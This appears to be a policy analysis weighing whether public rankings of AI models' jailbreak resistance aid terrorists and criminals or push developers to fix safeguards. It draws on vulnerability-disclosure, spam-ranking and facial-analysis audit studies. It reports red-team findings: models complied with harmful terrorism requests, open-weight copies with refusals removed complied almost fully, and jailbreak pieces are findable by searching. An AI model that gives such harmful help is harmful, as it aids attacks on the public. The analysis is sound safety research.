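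According to Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI*, the magazine of Islamic State's Khorasan branch ranked mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The magazine pointed readers to privacy-focused tools for sensitive questions and criticised systems it linked to the Israeli military. Those concerns are about surveillance and politics. The branch also produces a technical bulletin for members and sympathisers, which *Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) analyses, so its followers already have a trusted source of advice about technology.

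Many attackers may simply use the chatbot they know. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that members of an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. But *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and that these involved at least 11 different tools.

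Less is public about how cybercriminals choose a model. Gleave mentioned that Google caught an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. Neither account explains why the attackers chose the model they used.

### Why the lack of a documented case means little

None of these accounts describes an attacker using a public jailbreak ranking to choose a model, but one would expect roughly the same result whether or not rankings help attackers.

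Reading a web page leaves almost no trace that anyone would connect with a later attack. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can examine what a banned user typed into their models, but they can't normally see what the user read beforehand. Investigators might find a ranking in a suspect's browsing history and have no reason to mention it. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reported that before Juelich's interviews, experts had mostly inferred jihadist groups' use of AI from what they left in forums and Telegram channels, and thought it was largely for propaganda. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before people would talk to her about its use of AI, which they described as much wider than that.

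A case would also have had little time to surface. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and most of the current rankings date from 2026.

The lack of public reports that attackers use the rankings is only weak evidence that they don't, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers use the rankings, and a 5% chance that such use would have been publicly reported by now. Seeing no report should lower the 50% estimate only to 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5), or about 49%.

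### The open-weight alternative

Instead of consulting a ranking, an attacker may do better to use one of the many open-weight models from which other people have already removed the refusals. Hadley writes that these altered copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals. Tech Against Terrorism included two of them in a pilot test of 27 models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its harmful requests.

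Unlike a hosted model, such a copy lets a terrorist work on private hardware without an account, and no company keeps a record of the conversation. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model as released and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution. It left these models, the easiest targets, off the first version of its list while it worked out a fair standard for them.

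The availability of free models limits how much harm a ranking of hosted models can do. If a free model would have given the attacker the same help, learning which hosted model has weak safeguards adds only convenience, but it adds more when the hosted model is more capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose files became public that month, with the leading American systems on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. Kimi completed 17 steps on average, and the best American systems completed 28.5. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. An attacker who wanted help with the steps Kimi couldn't complete would still have had a reason to look for a hosted model with weak safeguards.

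The most capable open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which is too many for a home computer. Hadley calls this a logistical problem that would disappear if someone offered an altered copy as an online service from a permissive country. Until then, an amateur who wants the best available help is more likely to use a chatbot.

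The recorded cases fit that pattern, since most of the tools they name are ordinary consumer chatbots. There are exceptions. GNET, for example, described an Islamic State supporter who used an open-source tool to spread translated propaganda. But the records probably undercount open-weight models, because a conversation with a model run at home is stored only on the user's own machine, while OpenAI receives a copy of a conversation with ChatGPT.

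### Novices and headlines

Attackers with forums, trainers and spare accounts are the most likely to already know what a ranking would tell them. A novice acting alone may have none of these resources. Novices also stand to gain the most from a compliant model because, as GNET (2026) argued, current models can diagnose problems and guide an inexperienced person through a technical project. In the search example, each refusal sets the novice back more than other attackers, and the novice is also the least likely to know where to start.

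A novice is unlikely to read a technical report but may well see a headline. The security company Adversa AI tested six chatbots, but Inquirer Tech's headline, "Study reveals Grok chatbot will detail how to make drugs", named only one. Interviewees in Juelich's study mentioned at least six tools, but Al Jazeera headlined its article about the study "Just ask Grok", and a Caribbean news site reprinted it. A ranking gives journalists a new name to put in a headline each time a different model ranks last.

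A novice who finds a weak model on a list like FAR.AI's still needs a jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that someone could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching, but Gleave said almost none of these pieces work alone.

Rankings based on plain requests are more directly useful to a novice. Tech Against Terrorism used no jailbreaks in its pilot and asked each question once, but still got meaningful help towards terrorism in about a third of the responses. Most of the 27 models it tested were open-weight. Anyone who knew which of them complied most readily could have got the same help without any skill. In his article, Hadley named only the three models that did best. He reported the results of the two altered copies separately, without naming them, and gave only overall figures for the rest.

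Press coverage also weakens the claim that rankings give novices something new. Adversa AI's test came before the current rankings, and a reader who remembered only its headline would have chosen Grok. In 2026, FAR.AI found a newer version of Grok the easiest of four models to break, so a ranking would have told that reader little new. A ranking adds more when it exposes a weak model that nobody suspected, or when an update weakens a model with a good reputation.

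## What happened when software flaws and exploits were published

Live jailbreak rankings are too new to have much of a record, but security researchers have argued for more than thirty years about what to publish when they find a software flaw. Their choices produced data on how fast vendors released fixes and how often attackers struck. Most of the data concern single flaws, not rankings of products. Vendors can also usually fix a software flaw completely with a patch, which is harder to do with a jailbreak in a model.

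### From secrecy to deadlines

At first, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor and kept quiet. The CERT Coordination Center, which Carnegie Mellon University set up in 1988, passed reports to vendors and published advisories, generally once patches existed. Vendors had little reason to hurry, since their customers didn't know about the flaws.

Some researchers lost patience and turned to full disclosure, publishing flaws at once, whether or not a patch existed. From 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq carried technical details of flaws and sometimes exploits. Supporters argued that users could then protect themselves and that embarrassed vendors would patch sooner. Opponents replied that it armed attackers while users had no defence. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who study information systems, explained on the LSE's business blog why the ideal of telling only defenders doesn't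 work: people don't divide neatly into good and bad, secrets leak, patches take time to reach every machine, and some attackers may already know about the flaw.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) wrote that its researchers had earlier spent more than a decade letting vendors set the schedule. Many fixes then took over six months, and some never came.

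The case for a deadline depends partly on how often attackers find the same flaws as researchers. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* covered research by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart on zero-days, flaws not yet known to the public. If separate groups rarely find the same flaw, secrecy protects users fairly well. Google Project Zero couldn't measure the overlap but judged it common enough to justify deadlines.

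AI has strengthened the argument for deadlines. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same bug. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

### The argument over exploits

Even people who accept that flaws should become public disagree about publishing exploits. Exploit-DB, run by the security training company OffSec, is a public archive of exploits. Metasploit, a free toolkit first released in 2003, packages exploits so that users can run them against a target without writing code. Companies use both to test whether their own systems are vulnerable and whether a patch has worked. Once an exploit is public, a vendor also can't easily dismiss the flaw as theoretical. But both tools also let people who couldn't have written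 an exploit themselves carry out attacks.

Google Project Zero publishes demonstration code, arguing that it usually covers only one step of an attack. An attacker would still have substantial work to do, it says, and anyone able to do that work could probably have found another way in. It also argues that defenders can use the code to decide which patches are urgent and to recognise an attack. This defence doesn't cover a finished Metasploit module or a jailbreak prompt that works when pasted.

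The dispute intensified in March 2021, after Microsoft released emergency patches for flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already exploiting. About a week later, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted an exploit on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, which removed it within hours. Critics objected that a patch was available and that GitHub was suppressing research on its owner's product. Others pointed out that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. That June, GitHub changed its rules to generally allow exploits, but reserved the right to restrict any that supported an ongoing attack.

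### Whether vendors patched faster

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the main statistical study of vendors' behaviour. It used data on flaws from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure raised the rate of patch releases nearly two and a half times.

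That rate is the chance that a vendor that hasn't yet released a patch will do so on a given day. Suppose, for example, that the daily chance is 1% while a flaw is secret. Half of such flaws would have a patch after 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have one after 27 days. Vendors also patched faster when CERT disclosed the flaw than when others did.

The raw data don't show this effect. A plot in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering evidence, of how long flaws in the team's 2001 to 2003 data went unpatched contradicted the popular belief that public disclosure hurries vendors. Finders may have tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors may have fixed those first, which would produce this pattern. The estimated speed-up therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between flaws. The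 estimate is still the best evidence that publicity itself makes vendors act faster, because it comes from comparing their behaviour with and without disclosure.

Google Project Zero's record is larger but has no comparison group. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. The count covers reports marked "New" or "Fixed" and appears to leave out those that vendors refused to fix, which carry a separate label.

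The record improved after February 2015, when the team began offering 14 extra days to vendors with a fix nearly ready. Its figures can be split at that date:

| | Flaws | Not fixed within 90 days | Published without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extension | 204 | 35 (17%) | 35 (17%) |
| With the extension available | 1,927 | 298 (15%) | 60 (3%) |

Vendors took longer than 90 days about as often in both periods. Most of the improvement came from giving them two more weeks, although some vendors may have used the extra time only because they had it.

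Changes in vendors' behavior are better evidence that deadlines work. One vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. Google Project Zero attributed both changes to its deadline policy, but it chose the two examples itself, and software security was also improving for other reasons at the time. The team also acknowledged that some vendors had prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. If those other flaws then took longer to fix, the 95.5% overstates the benefit to users. A jailbreak ranking could cause the same problem if developers fixed whatever the publisher tests and neglected the rest.

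### What attackers did

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured attacks with honeypots, which are computers that have no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspect. They recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Only 44 attracted any attacks.

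Each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. The simplest analysis compared changes in attack rates from one period to the next, with the secret flaws as a control group. Publishing a flaw appeared to add 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and patching a published flaw appeared to remove 0.48.

Both figures seem to result from a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the paper's averages gives an increase of about 0.27 for publishing and an effect near zero for patching. Attacks on published flaws fell over the year, and the 0.27 arises because attacks on secret flaws fell further, from an unusually high and very uncertain figure in the first period.

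The paper's regressions avoid that calculation, but they give very different effect sizes. In one, publishing is associated with only 0.11 more attacks a day and patching with 0.17 more. Another, which accounts for the time since publication, estimates that attacks jump when a flaw is published without a patch and then decline. It also estimates that patching reduces attacks by about 31 a day, which is hard to reconcile with raw averages below one. The study suggests that attacks increase after publication, but it doesn't establish by how much.

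In the same study, attackers took an average of 40 days to first attack a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days if it was published with one. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang took this to mean that attackers learned how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch. This matters less for hosted models, because their developers don't send users a patch that attackers could study.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days and in one case for 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

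That figure may overstate the harm of publication, because it is the top of a range and comes from an unusual group of flaws. Attackers already had a working exploit for all 18, and disclosure was often the moment when others could copy it. The study can't show what happens when someone announces a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. Secrecy kept the attacks rare, with 15 of the 18 flaws used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, but it also let them continue for a long time. Disclosure made the attacks common, but it also allowed defenders to start fixing the flaws.

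The largest study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws whose finders published them immediately (full disclosure) with flaws whose finders first went to vendors or security companies. It used 2.4 billion alerts collected in 2006 and 2007 from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks, spread them to more firms and raised a firm's risk of a first attack on any given day.

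The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. The two researchers explained on the LSE's blog that attacks began sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner, probably because firms put defences in place faster and attackers moved on. An earlier paper from the same project, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks overall with immediate disclosure.

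The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. The alerts recorded attempts, and an early attempt is more likely to hit an unprotected system. The attacks also reached more firms, some of which would otherwise not have been attacked. But a shorter burst is easier to prepare for than a year of quiet intrusions.

The effect was also stronger in busy periods. According to the paper, disclosure may do less good when defenders are already overburdened. That concern applies well to 2026, when AI is finding flaws faster than vendors are used to handling them.

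### Separating the announcement from the exploit

A ranking that names weak models resembles the announcement of a flaw more than the release of an exploit, so evidence about exploits could overstate the danger of rankings. Most of the attack studies can't separate announcements from exploits. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, for example, full disclosure could mean a short warning, a detailed description or working code.

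Few announced software flaws are followed by a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, or 4.2%. The median delay before an exploit appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a few took much longer. The flaws that most interest attackers often get an announcement and an exploit within the same week, so researchers have little time to observe the effect of the announcement alone.

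The best evidence on exploits comes from a series of reports by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, using data from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as others, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average.

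The factor of 15 probably overstates the exploits' effect. People write exploits for flaws that are serious, easy to use and present in popular software, and attackers prefer those flaws anyway. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 flaws are serious. Half of the serious flaws get a public exploit, and 40% are attacked whether or not they have one. Among the other 900, 2% get an exploit and 1% are attacked, again regardless of whether they have one. About 30% of the flaws with an exploit would then be attacked, compared with 3% of those without one, a nearly tenfold difference even though the exploits have no effect.

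The severity of a flaw distorts the evidence on fixes in the same way. A dangerous flaw attracts publicity, a fast patch and many attacks, so in a simple comparison publicity would appear to have sped up the patch and caused the attacks. Similarly, a popular AI model with weak safeguards would attract testers, journalists and misuse even without a published ranking.

This problem affects the 98-day figure less, because it comes from comparing flaws that all had exploit code and differed only in whether the patch came first. Another weakness is that code is sometimes published before the patch because someone has caught attackers using it, so the attacks caused the publication.

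The Cyentia data also cast doubt on whether published exploits make defenders act faster. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) reported on 473 exploited flaws and found that publishing an exploit before a patch gave attackers an average advantage of 47 days and didn't make companies fix the flaw with more urgency. These companies use the software and depend on vendors for patches, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that disclosure speeds vendors up.

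The table shows how far each study of attacks or exploits can isolate the two effects.

| Study | What it compares | Can it separate the announcement from the exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Arora, Nandkumar and Telang | Attacks on secret, published and patched flaws | In principle, because it records whether an exploit was available. |
| Bilge and Dumitras | Attacks before and after disclosure | No. Attackers had exploits for every flaw beforehand. |
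| Mitra and Ransbotham | Attacks after full and limited disclosure | No. Full disclosure covers both. |
| Householder and colleagues | Delay before an exploit appears | It separates the two events, but doesn't measure attacks. |
| Cyentia Institute | Attacks with and without exploit code, and with code before or after the patch | It estimates the effect of exploits, but not of announcements. |

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found no significant effect from the availability of an exploit. This is weak evidence that exploits have no effect, because the variable also counted written explanations as exploits, and so few of the flaws were attacked that the estimate was very imprecise. No study here gives a reliable figure for how many attacks follow from an announcement alone.

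### Less time between publication and attack

Attackers now need much less time to exploit a published flaw than they did when most of these studies were done. In the honeypot data from 2002 and 2003, the first attack came weeks after publication. Bilge and Dumitras saw exploits within 30 days for 42% of flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011.

The security company VulnCheck tracks the same interval in its *Exploitation Timelines*, which start when a flaw first becomes public and end at the first public evidence of exploitation. In a separate report on the first half of 2025, the company found that 32% of newly recorded exploited flaws had been exploited on or before the day of publication, up from about 24% in 2024. Publication can't have caused attacks that came before it, so a rise in such attacks is a reason not to rely on secrecy, rather than proof that publication has become more dangerous.

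AI has removed much of the delay between publication and the attacks that follow it. Silvanovich wrote that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they need no time. Project Zero used to withhold a flaw's details for 30 days after a patch so that users could install it. The team ended that practice in November 2026, saying it gave users a false sense of secrecy.

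Google Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details on day 90, regardless of when the patch arrives, under the new rules in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. If a vendor patches on day 47, the details stay secret until day 90 instead of day 77. A vendor that patches on day 90 loses the 30 days it would previously have had between patch and publication. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using is seven days.

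### Naming a product without the details

Project Zero has also tried something much closer to a jailbreak ranking. Since 29 July 2025, it has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor, long before any patch is due. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details.

Willis (2025) said the aim was to close a gap that users can't see. A chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver, the software that runs the chip, but phone makers still have to add the fix to their own products and send it to customers. With an early notice, phone makers know a fix is coming and outsiders can measure how long it takes to arrive. Willis expected more public attention on unfixed bugs, but denied that this would help attackers, calling the notice "an alert, not a blueprint". In Schneier (2025), *Google Project Zero Changes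 Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said he had mixed feelings about the policy.

The argument that a notice is harmless was more convincing when finding the flaw took an expert months. It holds that announcing a flaw in Android's media server, for example, gives an attacker almost no information, because everyone already assumes that complex software contains flaws, as Google Project Zero pointed out. On 30 October 2026, according to its *Reporting Transparency* page, the team reported at least two flaws in Apple's "Image Frameworks". An attacker with a capable AI model could use that to decide where to search.

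Project Zero nevertheless kept the notices when it rewrote its policy in November 2026, the same month it described how much faster attackers had become. The team presumably hadn't seen serious harm from more than a year of notices, though its decision to keep them isn't a measurement of harm.

The effect on fixes is no clearer. By 17 March 2026, the table of open reports on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* page was empty, so vendors had either fixed or rejected every flaw announced in 2025. But they were already fixing more than 95% before the trial began. A proper test would compare how quickly phone makers and others passed the fixes on before and after July 2025, since the notices were meant to shorten that delay.

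A jailbreak ranking gives attackers more than these notices do. Project Zero's list doesn't compare products or indicate how hard a flaw was to find, and a vendor with many entries may have received more of the team's attention. FAR.AI's ranking compares models and indicates how hard their flaws were to find, and the differences between models were large. The notices also put a different kind of pressure on vendors, because each refers to a specific flaw whose full details the vendor already has and gives the date those details will become public. A developer near the bottom of a ranking may have neither a list of jailbreaks to fix nor a deadline.

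### A public list of flaws under attack

Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually within two or three weeks for new ones, and urged everyone else to do the same.

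Attackers learn fairly little from the catalogue, because it lists only flaws that at least one of them is already exploiting. Others may still learn that an attack works in practice. Defenders gain more, since they have far too many flaws to fix at once and can use the catalogue to decide which to fix first.

Organisations fix listed flaws faster. In September 2023, CISA reported that federal agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The ratings company Bitsight, which scans organisations' systems from outside, published a wider comparison in 2024. It found a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others.

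Part of that difference would exist without the catalogue. CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, and security staff would have hurried to fix many of them after reading the news or the vendor's warning. Comparing repair rates for the same flaw shortly before and after its listing would give a better estimate of the catalogue's effect, provided the listing didn't coincide with a burst of attacks.

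Federal agencies are also legally required to fix the flaws in the catalogue. Bitsight found that they met CISA's deadlines more often than organisations without that duty, which suggests that the legal requirement had an effect beyond that of publication. But a median of 174 days is far longer than the two or three weeks that CISA allows, so most organisations without a legal duty left a publicly listed and actively exploited flaw open for months.

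## Whether naming the worst performers made them improve

CISA's catalogue and Project Zero's notices list individual flaws, whereas a ranking puts companies or products in order, so one of them has to come last. The embarrassment of coming last might lead a company to make fixes even if it learns nothing new about its weaknesses from the ranking.

### The spam rankings

Researchers have tested this most directly with spam. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have secretly taken over, so an organisation that sends a lot of it probably has weak security. But the organisation bears little of the harm. Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, cite estimates that spam costs other people about 100 times what it earns the spammers. Jailbreaks create a similar problem, since the people harmed when someone misuses a model are rarely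 its developer's customers.

The team launched SpamRankings.net in May 2011. Each month, for each country it covered, the site named the ten networks (blocks of internet addresses run by one organisation) that had sent the most spam. It covered the United States from May, Canada from June, and Belgium and Turkey from July. For comparison, the team collected but did not publish the same data on Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran.

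The study covered 1,718 networks until January 2012. After adjusting for each network's size and earlier spam, it estimated that the ranking led networks in the ranked countries to send about 17,800 fewer spam messages a month, a drop of 16% from their previous average. Networks that had sent the most spam cut it the most.

The security chief of one medical centre told the researchers that after the centre came first on the list, staff traced thousands of spam messages to one user. They had her change her password, which stopped the spam at once. The next month they found a second user with the same problem. The chief said the listing gave them an extra reason to "stay clean".

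The 16% estimate is weaker than it looks because the team ranked countries where it expected publicity, rather than assigning them at random. The ranked and unranked countries also differed a lot. In Indonesia, a single network sent 83% of the spam on average, while the largest American sender accounted for 7%.

A bigger problem is that American spam had already fallen sharply before the first ranking appeared. The paper's figures imply a drop from about 154 million observed messages in March 2011 to 57 million in April. Microsoft and others had shut down Rustock, the largest known network of hijacked computers, in March. The study's baseline for each network averages March and April, so part of the decline it attributes to the ranking may have happened before the ranking appeared.

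The table compares each ranked country with its unranked partner. The first pair of columns uses the paper's own "before" periods, which all include March. The second pair uses only April.

| Ranked / unranked country | Fall from the paper's baseline: ranked | Unranked | Fall from April 2011: ranked | Unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States / Indonesia | 69% | 50% | 42% | 51% |
| Canada / Malaysia | 49% | 42% | 10% | 45% |
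| Belgium / Netherlands | 56% | 71% | 56% | 67% |
| Turkey / Iran | 45% | 20% | 45% | 36% |

Spam fell further in the ranked country in three of the four pairs with the paper's baseline, but further in the unranked country in three of the four with the April baseline. One month is a noisy baseline, and national totals don't adjust for differences between networks. Still, the result is poor evidence that the ranking worked, because leaving out one month can reverse it.

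The effect may also have faded. Tang and colleagues estimate a reduction of 15,500 messages in the first month, a peak of about 37,000 in the fifth, and 13,300 in the seventh, though they describe the effect as growing over time.

In the same data, networks cut their spam less when the worst sender in their country sent a very large amount, perhaps because they looked respectable by comparison. If so, one terrible model at the bottom of a jailbreak ranking could reduce the pressure to fix the second worst. But even in Turkey, whose worst sender was larger than any other ranked country's, the estimated effect would offset only about 4% of the estimated benefit.

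### Public and private reports

The 2011 study also couldn't separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of information, because the medical centre might have acted just as quickly on a private email. In *How would information disclosure influence organizations’ outbound spam volume?*, He, Lee and colleagues (2016) designed a randomised experiment that could separate the two effects.

Brooks's article *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, from the University of Texas business school, describes how researchers sorted 7,919 American companies into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One company in each group heard nothing. Another got a private email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible and its rank among its peers. The third got a similar email with a notice that anyone could look up its results on a public website.

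Over the next six months, the companies with private reports did no better than those that received no report. The heaviest-spamming quarter of the companies with public reports cut their spam by a third. The smaller spammers didn't respond, probably because their volumes were too low to worry about. Service and technology companies responded most.

This is the best evidence that publicity adds to the effect of a warning. Both groups received nearly the same information, including their rank, so the difference should come from the public website. The main caveat is that the effect appeared only among the worst quarter. A result for a subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than a result for all the companies, although the worst performers probably have the most to lose from publicity.

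A later experiment had more mixed results. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues studied 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. They used emails and websites to tell a random half of the firms how they ranked on a security index, which combined outgoing spam with the number of phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords) on a firm's servers. Spam fell in one of the two data sources but not the other. Phishing sites declined only among firms that weren't web hosting companies.

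A hosting company may be reluctant to act against a phishing site when the site's owner is a paying customer. Other firms have no such tie to the site, which was put on their server without permission. An AI developer could be in either position. Blocking jailbreaks does its business little harm if the safeguards affect only people seeking harmful help, but more if they also annoy paying customers with legitimate questions.

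Hospitals are a useful check because researchers have studied the effects of public reporting on them for decades. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes a Wisconsin experiment with the same three-way design. A public report ranked 24 hospitals in the south of the state by deaths and complications, and its publishers put copies in the local newspaper and in libraries. Managers at a second set of hospitals got a private report, and a third set got none. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups.

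That agrees with the spam experiment, but *Exploring the transparency mechanism and evaluating the effect of public reporting* points out that the researchers didn't choose the comparison hospitals at random. Greater effort doesn't guarantee better care. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* cites a randomised trial in which publishing quality scores didn't significantly improve the treatment of heart attacks or heart failure. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021), a review of two decades of research, begins by noting that earlier studies disagreed.

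### The facial-analysis audit

The nearest precedent in AI is an audit called Gender Shades. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that label the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the names removed. In February 2018 they publicly named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its service as Face++.

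Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the small facial-recognition company Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
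| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

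The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less informative than it seems, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They might have improved as much as the named companies from a worse start, or not at all. The audit also affected Kairos, which had responded publicly to the findings. Only three companies were named, so one unusually responsive firm can make up a third of the evidence.

The study also can't show that public naming was necessary. The companies had about seven weeks' private notice before *The New York Times* reported the results, and knew publication was coming. Their updates were a response to a warning, a deadline and publicity together, so a publisher that copied only the publicity might get a different result.

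The audit resembles a jailbreak ranking because outsiders tested competing companies' hosted AI services without their help, named the companies and later repeated the test.

Criminals gained nothing from learning that IBM's service misclassified darker-skinned women, so the audit can't show whether the benefits of publicity outweigh the help it gives attackers. The flaw was probably also easier to fix. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all emphasised better training data, and they didn't face opponents who adapt to new safeguards, as people who write jailbreaks do. The audit is good evidence that AI companies will work on a weakness after someone names them, but fixes for jailbreaks may take longer and not last as long.

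### When a private warning is enough

Private warnings worked well after Heartbleed, unlike in the spam experiment. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use for encryption, and it let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014 and received enormous press coverage. Popular sites fixed it quickly. But patching levelled off after two weeks, according to the summary of a talk to the CCC, a German hackers' association, by the researchers who tracked the repairs. SecurityWeek reported that 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

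Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, emailed the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines in two waves, using those still waiting for an email as a comparison group. Operators who had been emailed patched 47% more often. This is a relative increase, so if 20 of every 100 machines would have been patched anyway, the emails would raise that to about 29 and leave 71 vulnerable.

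Other private notices have achieved less. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about weaknesses such as industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, but most recipients still did nothing. Many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and reminders didn't help.

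The difference between Heartbleed and spam is probably who gets harmed. Heartbleed exposed an operator's own passwords and customer data, so someone who had overlooked a vulnerable server had good reason to fix it after reading the email. A company that sends spam mostly harms strangers, so telling it about the problem gives it no new reason to act. Publicity gives it one by putting its reputation at risk.

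By that logic, a private report should be enough when a developer would fix a jailbreak if it knew about it. A ranking should help more when the developer knows its model is weak but has other priorities. However, a ranking alone may not show the developer where to start. The spam emails listed some of the addresses responsible, so even a company motivated by embarrassment knew what to look at first.

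### What a ranking needs in order to work

The successful cases had owners who couldn't pass the blame to someone else. Every network on SpamRankings.net belonged to a named organisation, and each facial-analysis service had one company behind it. The Heartbleed news stories, by contrast, covered a flaw shared by a huge number of operators, most of them unnamed. The owner of a hosted AI model would also find it hard to pass the blame, but the owner of an open-weight model could do so more easily because other people run the copies.

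The repairs also took little work, at least where anyone described them. The medical centre changed two passwords. In the Asian experiment, firms responded more in places with better-developed information technology, which suggests that firms need skills as well as willingness. FAR.AI found that other developers already defend against the attacks that broke the weakest models, which implies that a repair exists, though not that it is easy. If a developer needs six months to train a better model, a bad ranking may make that work start sooner without doing much for users in the meantime.

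Publicity works only if it reaches people with some power over the ranked company. The service companies that responded strongly in the spam experiment included banks, hospitals and universities, which depend on people trusting them with a lot of personal data. Many chatbot users, however, have no personal reason to avoid a model that would help someone else build a weapon, and some may prefer one that refuses less. Pressure on AI developers is more likely to come from business customers, governments and journalists, so a ranking that none of them reads may have little effect.

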